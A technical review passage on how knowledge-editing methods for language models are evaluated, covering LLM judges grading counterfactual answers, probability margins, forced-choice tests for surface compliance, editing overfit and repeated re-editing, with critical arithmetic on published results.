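Many test edits, including every CounterFact edit, install false statements. To grade them, the judge must accept answers that may contradict what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can do this. They took questions from four question-answering datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For each question, they also wrote two full-sentence candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. The judge had to accept a candidate if it matched the reference provided and reject it otherwise.

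With the original references, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions. When the researchers replaced the references with random answers of the same type, such as one person's name for another's, its accuracy fell to 49.8%. The judge should accept half of the candidates and reject the other half, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%. It erred mostly by rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. Plausible false references lowered accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

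In another test, Lee and colleagues used questions that the judge itself answered incorrectly and made its wrong answer the reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judge was not generally failing to follow instructions. The gap was also larger for stable facts than for facts that change quickly, probably because the judge has firmer knowledge of the stable ones.

A better prompt helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before the verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points, though the same request reduced the loss for plausible swaps from 22.0 points to 17.8. The choice of judge mattered more, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Larger size alone did not consistently help. A Qwen model trained to reason lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, compared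 with 49.3 for its counterpart without that training. Current judges may have much less of this problem than the judges used in many published editing papers.

This bias makes edits look less successful than they are, the opposite of what teacher forcing does. Yang and colleagues prompted their judge to grade "according to the gold target" but did not tell it to set aside what it knows. But the bias cannot have been large in all their experiments. The judge accepted 91.6% of the false CounterFact answers from one finetuned Llama 3 model, so it can have wrongly rejected at most 8.4% of them.

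*EtCon* uses an even less suitable judge prompt, which instructs the judge to reject an answer that is "factually wrong or contradicts the gold target". For a CounterFact edit, a successful answer is factually wrong but agrees with the target, so it is unclear which half of the rule the judge should apply.

Li, Zhang and colleagues address the conflict explicitly in their prompt. They describe the task as counterfactual, make the reference answers the only authority, and forbid the judge to use real-world knowledge to "correct, override, or dispute" them. They repeat this reminder just before the case to grade. They tell the judge to look for a final answer that the model commits to, to ignore background discussion unless it makes the answer ambiguous, and to fail a response that rejects the new answer in favour of another. They also require step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, which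 may work against the other instructions, because GPT-4o did worse with such reasoning when the false answer was implausible. Their judge was a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the effect may not carry over.

The 14 Irene edit avoids this difficulty because its new answer is true, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge of astronomy would give the same verdict as one that relied on the reference.

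### How often judges agree with people

Human graders do not agree perfectly either. In *Judging the Judges*, three people graded 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. That is a reasonable upper limit on the agreement to expect from an LLM judge on short factual answers.

Recent LLM judges come fairly close to human judgment. The nearest case to text editing is *SAKE* (2025), which tests edits to models that process audio. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people on 98.6% of 210 sampled verdicts about correctness. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which removes knowledge from a model's weights, tested whether its judge did at least as well as a randomly chosen human annotator. The judge passed this test, which used 120 questions and allowed it a small margin.

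LLM judges agree with human graders less often on harder material. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports 92.7% agreement on 300 answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests recall of obscure facts, reports between 90.1% and 93.4% with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, depending on which model's answers it graded. The judge's errors in that test largely cancelled out, so its average score was only 1.4 points higher than the human graders' average.

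In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the LLM judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The two kinds of error did not cancel out, so the judge marked only 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. The judge was often stricter than people about answers that were right but not specific enough.

The effect of such errors depends on how good the editor is. If p is the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, then

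judge's score = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The legal study gives a = 61.2/72.0 = 85% and b = 0.9/28.0 = 3.2%. With this judge, an editor that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 77%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 11%. The ranking would be correct, but the gap would shrink from 80 points to 65. Answers to ZsRE questions are shorter and easier to grade, so the distortion should be smaller there.

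These figures come mostly from unedited models, so the validation samples may contain few of the loops and reversals that edited models produce. Yang and colleagues say the judge did better than exact match in their own human check, but give no figures.

The length of an output may also bias an LLM judge. Gu and colleagues note that most new answers have fewer than five tokens, while evaluations often let the model write up to 512. They argue that grading such long outputs introduces significant bias, but the study they cite is about position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues mention earlier findings that judges favour longer outputs, which would raise the scores of models that produce unnecessary text. The truncation experiments of Yang and colleagues can't isolate the effect of length, because their longer outputs also contained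 repetition and false statements. A cleaner test would grade the same correct answer with and without added harmless text.

Judges are also slow. Gu and colleagues estimate that a judge would take 651 minutes to grade their test set one answer at a time, compared with under 2 minutes for exact match on generated text. In practice, they ran 100 requests in parallel.

### One text, one question

Even a perfect judge of the output text would miss differences in token probabilities. Suppose two edited models receive the question about 14 Irene. The first gives "John" a probability of 0.90 as the next token and the first token of "Aubert" a probability of 0.001. The second gives them 0.40 and 0.35. If both models then complete the name, greedy decoding produces "John Russell Hind" from each, and both outputs pass exact match and the judge.

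The output shows that "John" came first for this wording of the question, but not how close "Aubert" was or which name the model would pick if the question mentioned both. Exact match and the judge each grade one reply to one question, and the old answer doesn't have to appear in the question or the reply.

Gu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can assess only "surface-level text" and cannot verify that the new fact has replaced the old one. This limit arguably comes from the question at least as much as from the judge. Ye and colleagues had a judge grade answers to questions that require a second step, such as which food is associated with the city that Spike Hughes comes from. On their 0-to-5 scale, an answer that relies on the old city gets 0, even if the model mentions the new one first. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a judge for questions that offer both the old and the new answer.

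Exact match can also grade harder questions. In the forced-choice test that Gu and colleagues propose, the model replies with a single letter, and scoring only requires comparing it with the correct letter. The letter is surface text, just like "John Russell Hind", but it carries different information because the question put "Aubert" next to the new answer.

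## Probability margins between the old and the new answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including those it doesn't write, so researchers can compare the old and new answers directly. They feed the model the question about 14 Irene followed by "John Russell Hind", multiply the probabilities of the name's tokens, and do the same with "Aubert". Supplying the earlier tokens doesn't inflate the result, because the product equals the probability that the model would write that name next when sampling.

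### Counting which answer is ahead

The simplest comparison dates from ROME's evaluation on CounterFact, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* used it again for MEMIT. An edit succeeds if

P(new answer | prompt) > P(true answer | prompt)

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalization applies the same comparison to paraphrases. Specificity reverses it for prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the true answer should remain more probable. Li and colleagues score RLEdit this way on CounterFact, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still calls this the standard protocol.

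The true answer comes from Wikidata and may differ from the model's answer before the edit. Fang and colleagues describe it as the model's "original output", but in the MEMIT experiments GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ranked the false answer above the true one in 15.2% of cases before any editing. In other cases, the model's original answer may have been neither of these.

The criterion also doesn't measure how far the new answer leads the true one. If the new answer has a probability of 0.2% and the true answer 0.1%, the edit passes, although the model will almost certainly write something else. ROME's evaluation therefore also included the average difference between the two probabilities. On GPT-2 XL, 96.4% of paraphrases passed, but their average difference was 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompts.

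A badly damaged model can still score well on efficacy. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a form of finetuning reached 99.4% efficacy, yet the MEMIT paper reports "complete generation failure". ROME scored 50.2% on efficacy, 50.4% on paraphrases and 50.2% on specificity, about what a model would get by ranking each pair of answers at random. The unedited model scored 15.2% on efficacy, so ROME's 50.2% could be mistaken for partial success.

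### The likelihood margin

Gu and colleagues measure how far ahead the new answer is. Let θ be the model's weights before editing and θ′ the weights afterwards. For an edited question x with old answer a and new answer y, a paraphrase x′, and an unrelated question u that the original model answered with b, they compute

Δedit = log Pθ′(y | x) − log Pθ′(a | x)

Δequiv = log Pθ′(y | x′) − log Pθ′(a | x′)

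Δunrel = | log Pθ′(b | u) − log Pθ(b | u) |

Here, a is the model's own old answer, such as "Aubert". Δedit and Δequiv compare two answers within the edited model, and a positive value means the new answer is more probable. Δunrel compares one answer across the original and edited models, so an edit without side effects would give 0.

Raising e to the power of a margin turns it into a ratio of probabilities. The table gives each reported value with its ratio in brackets.

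| Model | Editor | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 14.40 (1.8 million) | 10.94 (56,000) | 6.32 (560) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RLEdit | 8.17 (3,500) | 6.65 (770) | 4.71 (110) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraEdit | 2.95 (19) | 0.99 (2.7) | 2.46 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 3.41 (30) | 4.32 (75) | 14.48 (1.9 million) |
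| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLEdit | 3.39 (30) | 2.95 (19) | 4.74 (110) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UltraEdit | −7.28 (1/1,450) | −7.69 (1/2,200) | 11.40 (89,000) |

These are averages of logarithms, so each ratio is a geometric mean and a few extreme edits can change it a lot. If 70% of edits had a margin of 13 and the other 30% had a margin of −3, the average would be 8.2, about the same as RLEdit's on Llama, although the old answer would still be more probable in those 30%. Gu and colleagues do not report the share of edits with a positive margin. On Qwen, AlphaEdit and RLEdit have almost the same average margin, but AlphaEdit scores 64.0% on exact match and RLEdit 42.9%.

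They also give no margin for the unedited model. It would presumably be negative, since that model wrote the old answer. If it were −5, UltraEdit's margin of 2.95 on Llama would mean a shift of almost 8.

### Answer length

The published formulas do not divide by the number of tokens. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the margin favours the shorter answer.

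If each word is again one token, and the edited model gives each word of "John Russell Hind" a probability of 0.6 after the words before it, the whole name has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. If "Aubert" has a probability of 0.3, the margin is log(0.216/0.3) = −0.33, even though token accuracy is 100% and greedy decoding produces "John Russell Hind". In a close case like this one, normalization can change the sign of the margin. Averaging the log-probability over tokens gives −0.51 for the new answer and −1.20 for the old one, a margin of +0.69.

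Answer length may also distort the figures for unrelated questions. On Qwen, UltraEdit barely changed the judge's specificity score (from 34.5% to 35.2%), although its figure of 11.40 suggests severe disruption. If the original model's answers were full sentences, small shifts at many tokens could add up to a large total. A shift of 0.38 per token over 30 tokens would add up to 11.40.

### High token accuracy with a negative margin

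UltraEdit raises Qwen's token accuracy on the edited questions from 41.92% to 74.20%. But the edited model's margin is −7.28, so the old answer is still on average (geometric mean) about 1,450 times as probable as the new one.

Answer length alone cannot explain this result. Most new answers have fewer than five tokens. If each of four tokens had a probability of at least one half, the answer's log-probability would be at least 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77, and the margin could not be lower than that even if the old answer had a probability of 1. Some of the new answers must therefore contain tokens to which the edited model assigns a very low probability.

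Suppose the edited model gives "John" a probability of 0.05% and "Aubert" 70%, but gives "Russell" and "Hind" 95% each, given the words before them. Token accuracy is 67%, because two of the three words are right. The margin is log(0.0005 × 0.95² / 0.7) = −7.35. Token accuracy counts "John" as one miss out of three however improbable it is, while the margin falls as its probability falls.

The model's written answers are consistent with the negative margin. On Qwen, UltraEdit raises the exact-match score from 13.2% to 23.3% and the judge's score from 22.9% to 31.3%. The model still seldom writes the new answer, so most of these edits are failures, not cases of surface compliance. The negative margin doesn't rule out some effect from the edits, since the unedited model's margin may have been even lower.

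### What a large margin can miss

A positive margin has a different weakness, because editors directly optimize one of its terms. Like ROME, MEMIT searches for a stored value that makes the new answer probable after the edited prompt. The log of that probability is the first term of Δedit, so a large margin on the edited question, like high token accuracy, partly measures whether the optimization worked.

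The new answer can also overtake the old one without any change to the computation that supports the old one. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For two one-token answers the sum cancels, leaving

margin = logit(new) − logit(old)

If an edit adds 14 to the new answer's logit and leaves the old answer's logit unchanged, the margin between their log-probabilities rises by 14. The old answer's probability falls only because the probabilities must sum to one. Real edits may change both logits, and the margin does not show whether an edit changed one or both.

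An edit that makes a name more probable after one prompt may not do so after another. When a question lists "Aubert" as option A and "John Russell Hind" as option B, the model must answer with a letter, and raising the probability of a name does not train the model to choose the letter beside it. Gu and colleagues say that margins capture only "local probability shifts". Their main example is RLEdit on Llama, which does poorly in their forced-choice test despite the factor of 3,500.

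### Editing overfit

An edit can also raise the new answer's probability on questions where that answer makes no sense. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls this editing overfit and introduces a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it. In the paper's example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. The edited model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

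They edited GPT-J with ROME and measured the probabilities of three answers to such two-step questions: the correct answer given the edit (Jobs's college), the answer from before the edit (Gates's college), and the edit's new answer (Jobs himself).

| Two-step questions, GPT-J | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the edit's new answer | 0.27% | 41.03% |
| Average probability of the correct answer | 5.20% | 17.96% |
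| Average probability of the pre-edit answer | 12.61% | 3.65% |
| Correct answer beats the pre-edit answer | 30.66% | 80.92% |
| Correct answer beats the edit's new answer | 94.16% | 34.91% |

After ROME edits, the correct answer was more probable than the pre-edit answer in 81% of cases. But in about 65% of cases it was not more probable than the edit's new answer, which the first comparison leaves out. On direct questions, ROME had passed the probability comparison for 99.9% of edited prompts and 99.3% of paraphrases.

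The problem was worse for questions about the same subject but a different relation, such as when Microsoft was founded. For these questions, the edit's new answer had an average probability of 54.15%, and the correct answer was more probable in only 6.77% of cases, down from 80.35% before editing. For questions with a different subject and the same relation, such as who founded Amazon, this share fell only slightly, from 84.28% to 79.64%. ROME had therefore tied the new answer mainly to the subject, and MEMIT showed the same pattern. Ordinary finetuning also tied it to the relation, and the share for questions like the Amazon one fell to 9.74%.

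Overfitting is a reason to doubt that a large margin reflects a properly changed fact, but it is not evidence that the model still stores the old fact. On the two-step questions, the edits removed most of the pre-edit answer's probability and more than tripled the correct answer's, so they had some of the intended effect.

A good margin on paraphrases does not rule out overfitting either. When Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT extra paraphrases to train on, its paraphrase score improved and its scores on all the other tasks got worse. Their remedy trains the edited model to behave like an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. When added to ROME, it cut the new answer's probability on two-step questions from 41.03% to 11.12%, while success on paraphrases fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%.

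### Underconfidence after editing

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, compared how often edited models are right with how much probability they give their answers. A model's confidence in an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their miscalibration score groups answers by confidence, but the groups cancel out in the sum, leaving

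miscalibration = average confidence − accuracy

The edits installed false answers, for example that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the installed answer on 98.8% of the original prompts, with an average confidence of 92.5%. Its miscalibration was therefore −6.3 points, and a negative value means that the model is underconfident. On paraphrases, it gave the installed answer 64.2% of the time, with an average confidence of 55.6%.

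Part of the gap on the original prompts is unavoidable. A model that is right 98.8% of the time can be overconfident by at most 1.2 points, because no probability exceeds 100%. The paraphrases are more informative. With ROME, all ten models shifted toward underconfidence on paraphrases, by 0.6 to 21.9 points. Some were already underconfident before editing. The base version of Llama-3-8B went from −12.3 points to −14.3, so editing accounts for only 2 points of its final score.

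Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is sufficiently more probable than the alternatives, so there is no reason to raise its probability further. The remaining probability could go to the old answer, other wordings of the new one, or unrelated text. Underconfidence also doesn't require an incomplete weight change that leaves old knowledge behind. In the same study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was underconfident by 15.8 points on paraphrases when edited with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

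A model's confidence in the new answer can also fade as other edits accumulate. *CaseEdit* (2025) reports the probabilities that a model gave to five multiple-choice options, including the old and new answers. A single AlphaEdit edit moved much of the probability from the old answer to the new one. As the researchers added up to 200 unrelated edits, the new answer's probability gradually declined, and the other options gained slightly.

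## Forced choice between the old and the new answer

After an edit, a model may give the new answer, "John Russell Hind", a far higher probability than the old one, "Aubert", and still pick "Aubert" when a question lists both names. Gu and colleagues designed the Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question (SA-MCQ) to test for this. The edited model sees the question with the old and the new answer as options and replies with a letter. AlphaEdit does about as well on this test as on exact match. RLEdit and UltraEdit get the model to write the new answer for more than half of the questions, but on SA-MCQ the model picks that answer only slightly more often than before editing.

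### Building the test

The test needs an old answer for every question, so Gu and colleagues asked the unedited model ZsRE questions and recorded its answers. They then showed the model each question with its own answer, told it the answer was correct, and had it write three supporting passages of about 60 words. Finally, they gave the model these passages and asked the question again. If the second answer agreed with the first, they treated the old answer as a "firm belief" and kept the question. Otherwise they discarded the question.

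This check is weaker than the phrase "firm belief" suggests. Before answering again, the model reads a passage supporting its first answer, so it can pass by copying the name from the passage. The answer "Aubert" passed with the help of a passage about a radioactive isotope. A stricter check would be to ask the model the question several times in different words, without any passage.

For each question, a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote similar passages for the new answer and for a false alternative from the dataset (for 14 Irene, the German astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding). Another model, DeBERTa, checked that each passage implied its answer. The researchers reviewed 100 of these checks by hand and found that 98 were right. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with distinct old, new and alternative answers.

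The researchers then used AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit to install the new answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct through sequential editing, and also ran the three editors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They left out GPT-J because it followed instructions too poorly, and Mistral because AlphaEdit has no published settings for it and scored zero on it.

In the forced-choice prompt, the model must select the best option, using the given information and its own knowledge, and reply with only the letter. Option A is the old answer and option B is the new one. The field for given information contains "(none)" unless the experiment adds a passage. A three-option version adds C, "I am uncertain / not sure", which the model may choose if it is truly uncertain.

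Comparing the chosen letter with the model's freely written answer gives four possible outcomes for each edit:

| | Picks the new answer | Does not pick the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer | passes both tests | surface compliance |
| Does not write the new answer | surface failure | fails both tests |

"Writes" here means the generated text passes exact match. Surface failure is the reverse of surface compliance, because the model selects the new answer from a list but does not produce it unaided.

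### Three editors compared

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns give the gain over the unedited baseline in percentage points.

| Editor | Token accuracy | Exact match | Judge | Picks the new answer | Gain, exact match | Gain, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 45.74% | 18.10% | 34.00% | 33.7% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 84.40% | 79.4% | 59.9 | 45.7 |
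| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 58.90% | 41.9% | 54.4 | 8.2 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 56.60% | 37.3% | 40.4 | 3.6 |

When shown both answers, the unedited model already picks the new one for 33.7% of the questions, even though every old answer had passed the check for a firm belief. The new answers come from the dataset's reference answers, which are mostly true, and a model may recognize a true answer that it fails to recall.

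Exact match has a lower baseline than the forced choice, so it has more room to improve. AlphaEdit achieves 73% of the possible gain in exact match (59.9 of 81.9 points) and 69% in the forced choice (45.7 of 66.3). RLEdit achieves 66% and 12%, and UltraEdit achieves 49% and 5%.

AlphaEdit therefore largely passes the test. Gu and colleagues agree that it effectively modifies the model's memory, although their abstract calls surface compliance "pervasive". They add that its edits do more damage elsewhere. AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as they continued editing up to 20,000 facts. The damage was smaller after the edits in the main experiment, when the judge accepted 42.1% of answers to unrelated questions, compared with 44.4% for the unedited model.

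The editors' results may differ because they change different parts of the model. AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of the feed-forward networks in layers 4 to 8. RLEdit and UltraEdit, the two editors with small gains, change the same input-side matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. Running one of them on AlphaEdit's layers would help separate the effect of the method from that of the location.

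In their main chart, Gu and colleagues compare the forced-choice rate with the average of token accuracy, exact match and the judge's score. Token accuracy raises that average. For UltraEdit, the average is 68.3%, which is 31.0 points above the forced-choice rate, while exact match alone is 21.2 points above it.

The evidence for Qwen is more limited. The researchers plot its forced-choice results but don't state the numbers, so gains can be calculated only for Llama.

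### How much surface compliance there must be

Gu and colleagues do not state how many edits show surface compliance, but their scores put limits on the number. With RLEdit, the model writes the new answer for 725 of the 1,000 questions and picks it for 419. Even if all 419 were among the 725, the model would write the new answer without picking it for the other 306. In general,

P(writes but does not pick) ≥ P(writes) − P(picks)

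Surface compliance also has an upper limit, because it cannot occur more often than the model writes the new answer, or more often than the model fails to pick it.

| Editor | Surface compliance, minimum | Surface compliance, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 20.6% |
| RLEdit | 30.6% | 58.1% |
| UltraEdit | 21.2% | 58.5% |

AlphaEdit's maximum surface compliance is below the minimum for RLEdit and UltraEdit, so it has the least of the three, however the two sets of questions overlap. At least 42% (306 of 725) of the RLEdit edits that pass exact match fail the forced choice, as do at least 36% of UltraEdit's.

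The result depends somewhat on how researchers decide whether a model has written the new answer. If they use the judge's verdict instead of exact match, the minimum falls to 17.0% for RLEdit and 19.3% for UltraEdit, and rises to 5.0% for AlphaEdit. RLEdit changes the most because the judge rejects many of its outputs that pass exact match.

The unedited model picks the new answer for 33.7% of the questions but writes it for only 18.1% by exact match, so the same arithmetic puts surface failure at a minimum of 15.6% of the questions. This gap disappears when the judge scores the written answers, because it accepts 34.0% of them. Some apparent surface failures may therefore be correct answers in a form that exact match rejects.

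These limits hold only if both scores cover the same questions. An appendix to the paper casts some doubt on this, because it states that experiments that don't separate surface compliance from surface failure use only cases of surface failure. That can't be literally true of the forced-choice rates in the table, because the model picks the new answer in every case of surface failure, and all the rates would be 100%. The rates fit a mixture of outcomes, so they probably cover the full set of 1,000 questions.

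### Conflicting figures

Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit picked the new answer less often than the unedited model did, but their table shows both picking it more often, at 41.9% and 37.3% against 33.7% for the unedited model. Their statement may be about the three-option prompt, since in the same sentence they also mention a surge in uncertain replies, which would leave fewer replies that could give the new answer.

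The baseline also varies. The researchers gave the unedited model three versions of the prompt to check whether the order of the options or the wording mattered. The table shows the average rate at which the model picked the new answer and the standard deviation across the three versions.

| Prompt | New answer listed first | Old answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 40.7% ± 2.29 | 38.4% ± 3.04 |
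| Three options | 50.0% ± 2.66 | 51.3% ± 1.23 |

The order of the options made little difference to the unedited model. The researchers did not report this check for the edited models. The 33.7% baseline cannot be one of the values behind any of the four averages. Three values with a standard deviation of 3.04 can each lie at most √2 × 3.04 = 4.3 points from their mean, so the lowest possible value with two options and the old answer first is 34.1%. The 33.7% must come from another wording, another set of questions or another run.

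Adding the uncertain option raised the new answer's rate by 9 to 13 points, which could not happen if the option only drew replies away from the other two. The three-option percentages may exclude the uncertain replies, or the extra instruction may have changed how the model chose between the two names.

With a baseline of 40.7%, RLEdit's gain would shrink from 8.2 points to 1.2, and UltraEdit's would become a loss of 3.4. AlphaEdit would still gain 38.7 points. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether RLEdit and UltraEdit had a small positive effect or none, but AlphaEdit's gain is much larger than theirs either way. The researchers have released their code, so rerunning the unedited model should show which baseline is right.

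### False edits and four options

AlphaEdit does much worse in a forced-choice test by Jung and colleagues, who used edits that install false answers. One edit, from the corrected version of MQuAKE, replaces the United States with Indonesia as the country where jazz began. The prompt lists four options: the new answer, the old answer, an unrelated answer ("jazz") and "uncertain". The model writes a short reply, which counts as correct if it clearly identifies the new answer's option.

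| Model | Editor | Token accuracy | Writes the new answer | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% |

GLIME is the researchers' own editor. Llama edited with AlphaEdit has a 17.0-point gap between how often it writes the new answer and how often it picks it. There was no such gap in the ZsRE experiment. Jung and colleagues report that a substantial share of its replies still gave the old answer. Qwen edited with AlphaEdit seldom writes the new answer, so most of those edits failed in ordinary use despite a token accuracy of 98.6%.

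The difference from the ZsRE results is probably due in part to the kind of facts being edited. Before editing, Llama's token accuracy was 64.6% on the original MQuAKE answers and 20.0% on the new ones, so the model knew many of the facts the edits were meant to replace. In the ZsRE experiment, the new answers were mostly true and the old ones were often guesses like "Aubert". The percentages are also not directly comparable, because a model choosing among four options has more wrong answers to pick from than one choosing between two, and Jung and colleagues give no forced-choice baseline for the unedited model.

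Forgetting does not seem to explain AlphaEdit's low rate. After 1,000 sequential edits, the edited model wrote the new answer far more often for the latest 200 edits than for the first 200. But when it had to choose between the old and new answers, it picked the new one in about 40% of cases throughout the sequence.

A forced-choice score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the old answer. GLIME includes a training step on pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts, which helps the model keep its general abilities. Without this step, the model wrote the new answer almost as often as with it (82.6% instead of 83.0%), but its forced-choice score fell from 63.3% to 1.4%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model may have chosen one of the other options almost every time, or it may have stopped giving usable replies to multiple-choice questions.

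Small differences should also be interpreted with caution. When Jung and colleagues ran GLIME with a different random seed, the rate of writing the new answer barely changed (83.4%), but the forced-choice rate fell from 63.3% to 57.9%. UltraEdit's gain of 3.6 points is smaller than this 5.4-point drop, and Gu and colleagues report no repeat runs of their editors.

### Adding a passage to the question

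Gu and colleagues also used the space for given information to see how easily a passage could change the model's choice. They tried four kinds of passage:

- An old-answer passage is one that the unedited model wrote in support of its own answer.
- A new-answer passage gives accurate background, such as Hind's discovery of 14 Irene in May 1851.
- An alternative-answer passage attributes the discovery to Harding.
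- An irrelevant passage is about something else, such as Glenternie House, an estate in the Scottish Borders.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote all the passages except the old-answer ones. For the irrelevant passages, the researchers had it write about random facts and kept the three least similar to the other kinds. The table shows how often the edited model picked the new answer after one round of edits.

| Passage in the prompt | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
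|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Old-answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| New-answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Alternative-answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Irrelevant | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |

When the prompt includes a passage supporting the old answer, AlphaEdit's success rate drops from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that editing makes models more sensitive to context. But the prompt also tells the model to use the given information, and a model can follow a passage about Aubert even if no trace of "Aubert" remains in its weights. A useful control would be a passage supporting a third name, with that name added to the options. If the edited model followed that passage just as readily, the drop would not be specific to the old answer.

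The alternative-answer passage comes close to this control, except that Harding is not among the options. In the passage, Harding discovered the asteroid, but the model must choose between Aubert and Hind. AlphaEdit's rate falls to 53.6%, close to an even split. When the prompt includes the uncertain option, the edited models choose it much more often, which Gu and colleagues call "cognitive deadlock". Choosing "uncertain" is arguably sensible when the passage contradicts both names.

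New-answer passages bring every model to about 90%. The researchers write that edited models respond to these passages more sharply than the unedited model does. But in the table, the unedited model rises the most, by 54.8 points, compared with 51.6 for UltraEdit, 47.2 for RLEdit and 14.1 for AlphaEdit, which had the least room to improve.

Their statement refers to a separate chart, which tracks the rate as the number of passages grows from zero to three. The chart covers cases of surface compliance according to its caption, but should cover surface failures according to the appendix. Neither description fits the researchers' report that the rate falls with old-answer passages and rises with new-answer ones. In cases of surface compliance, the model never picks the new answer without a passage, so the rate would start at 0% and could not fall. In cases of surface failure, it would start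 at 100% and could not rise. The researchers may have sorted the questions only by whether the model wrote the new answer.

Adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt roughly halves how often the unedited model picks the new answer, from 33.7% to 17.6%. One such passage is a few lines about a Scottish estate, added to a question about who discovered an asteroid. The published prompt lists the old answer first, so one possible cause is a bias toward option A when the prompt is longer or more confusing. The check on option order does not appear to have included passages, so it cannot rule this out.

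AlphaEdit's model loses only 10 points here. Gu and colleagues conclude that a successful edit protects the model against irrelevant text, which fits the table. They also write that RLEdit and UltraEdit do slightly worse than the unedited model with irrelevant passages, but in the table both do slightly better.

### Editing the same facts three times

The last experiment changed the same 1,000 facts in successive rounds. The first round installed the new answers, such as Hind. The second replaced them with the false alternatives, such as Harding, and the third reinstalled the first round's answers. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model picked the answer that round had installed.

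| Editor | Round 1 (Hind) | Round 2 (Harding) | Round 3 (Hind again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the second round that edited knowledge is more brittle than knowledge from the original training. However, there is no baseline for judging whether the rates of about 8% for RLEdit and UltraEdit are the collapse they appear to be. The researchers describe models going back to the original answer in this round, which implies that the options were "Aubert" and "Karl Ludwig Harding". The unedited model's 33.7% is the rate at which it chose "Aubert" over a different option, "John Russell Hind". It may well have picked the false alternative less often than the true answer, in which case 8% could be close to the rate before editing.

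In the third round, every editor's rate is still below its first-round rate, by 22.6 points for AlphaEdit, 14.1 for RLEdit and 3.1 for UltraEdit. The researchers attribute this to persistent "representational residues" of the conflicting edits, and they state in the abstract that repeated editing permanently makes the model's memory less reversible. Three rounds can't show that an effect is permanent. They also never tried to restore "Aubert", which would be the most direct test of reversibility.

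The results with added passages are less uniform. With an irrelevant passage, AlphaEdit's rate falls from 69.4% in the first round to 64.6% in the third. It rises with the other three kinds, from 5.9% to 13.5% with an old-answer passage, from 93.5% to 96.0% with a new-answer passage, and from 53.6% to 60.8% with an alternative-answer passage. UltraEdit's rates with passages all stay within 3 percentage points of their first-round values.

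AlphaEdit's trouble with re-editing may also come from its design. In the second round, its penalty for disturbing the keys of earlier edits applies to 14 Irene, although the editor now has to change that very fact. If r is the change in output that would install "Harding" and δ is the change that the editor makes, the two terms for this key are

‖δ − r‖² + ‖δ‖²

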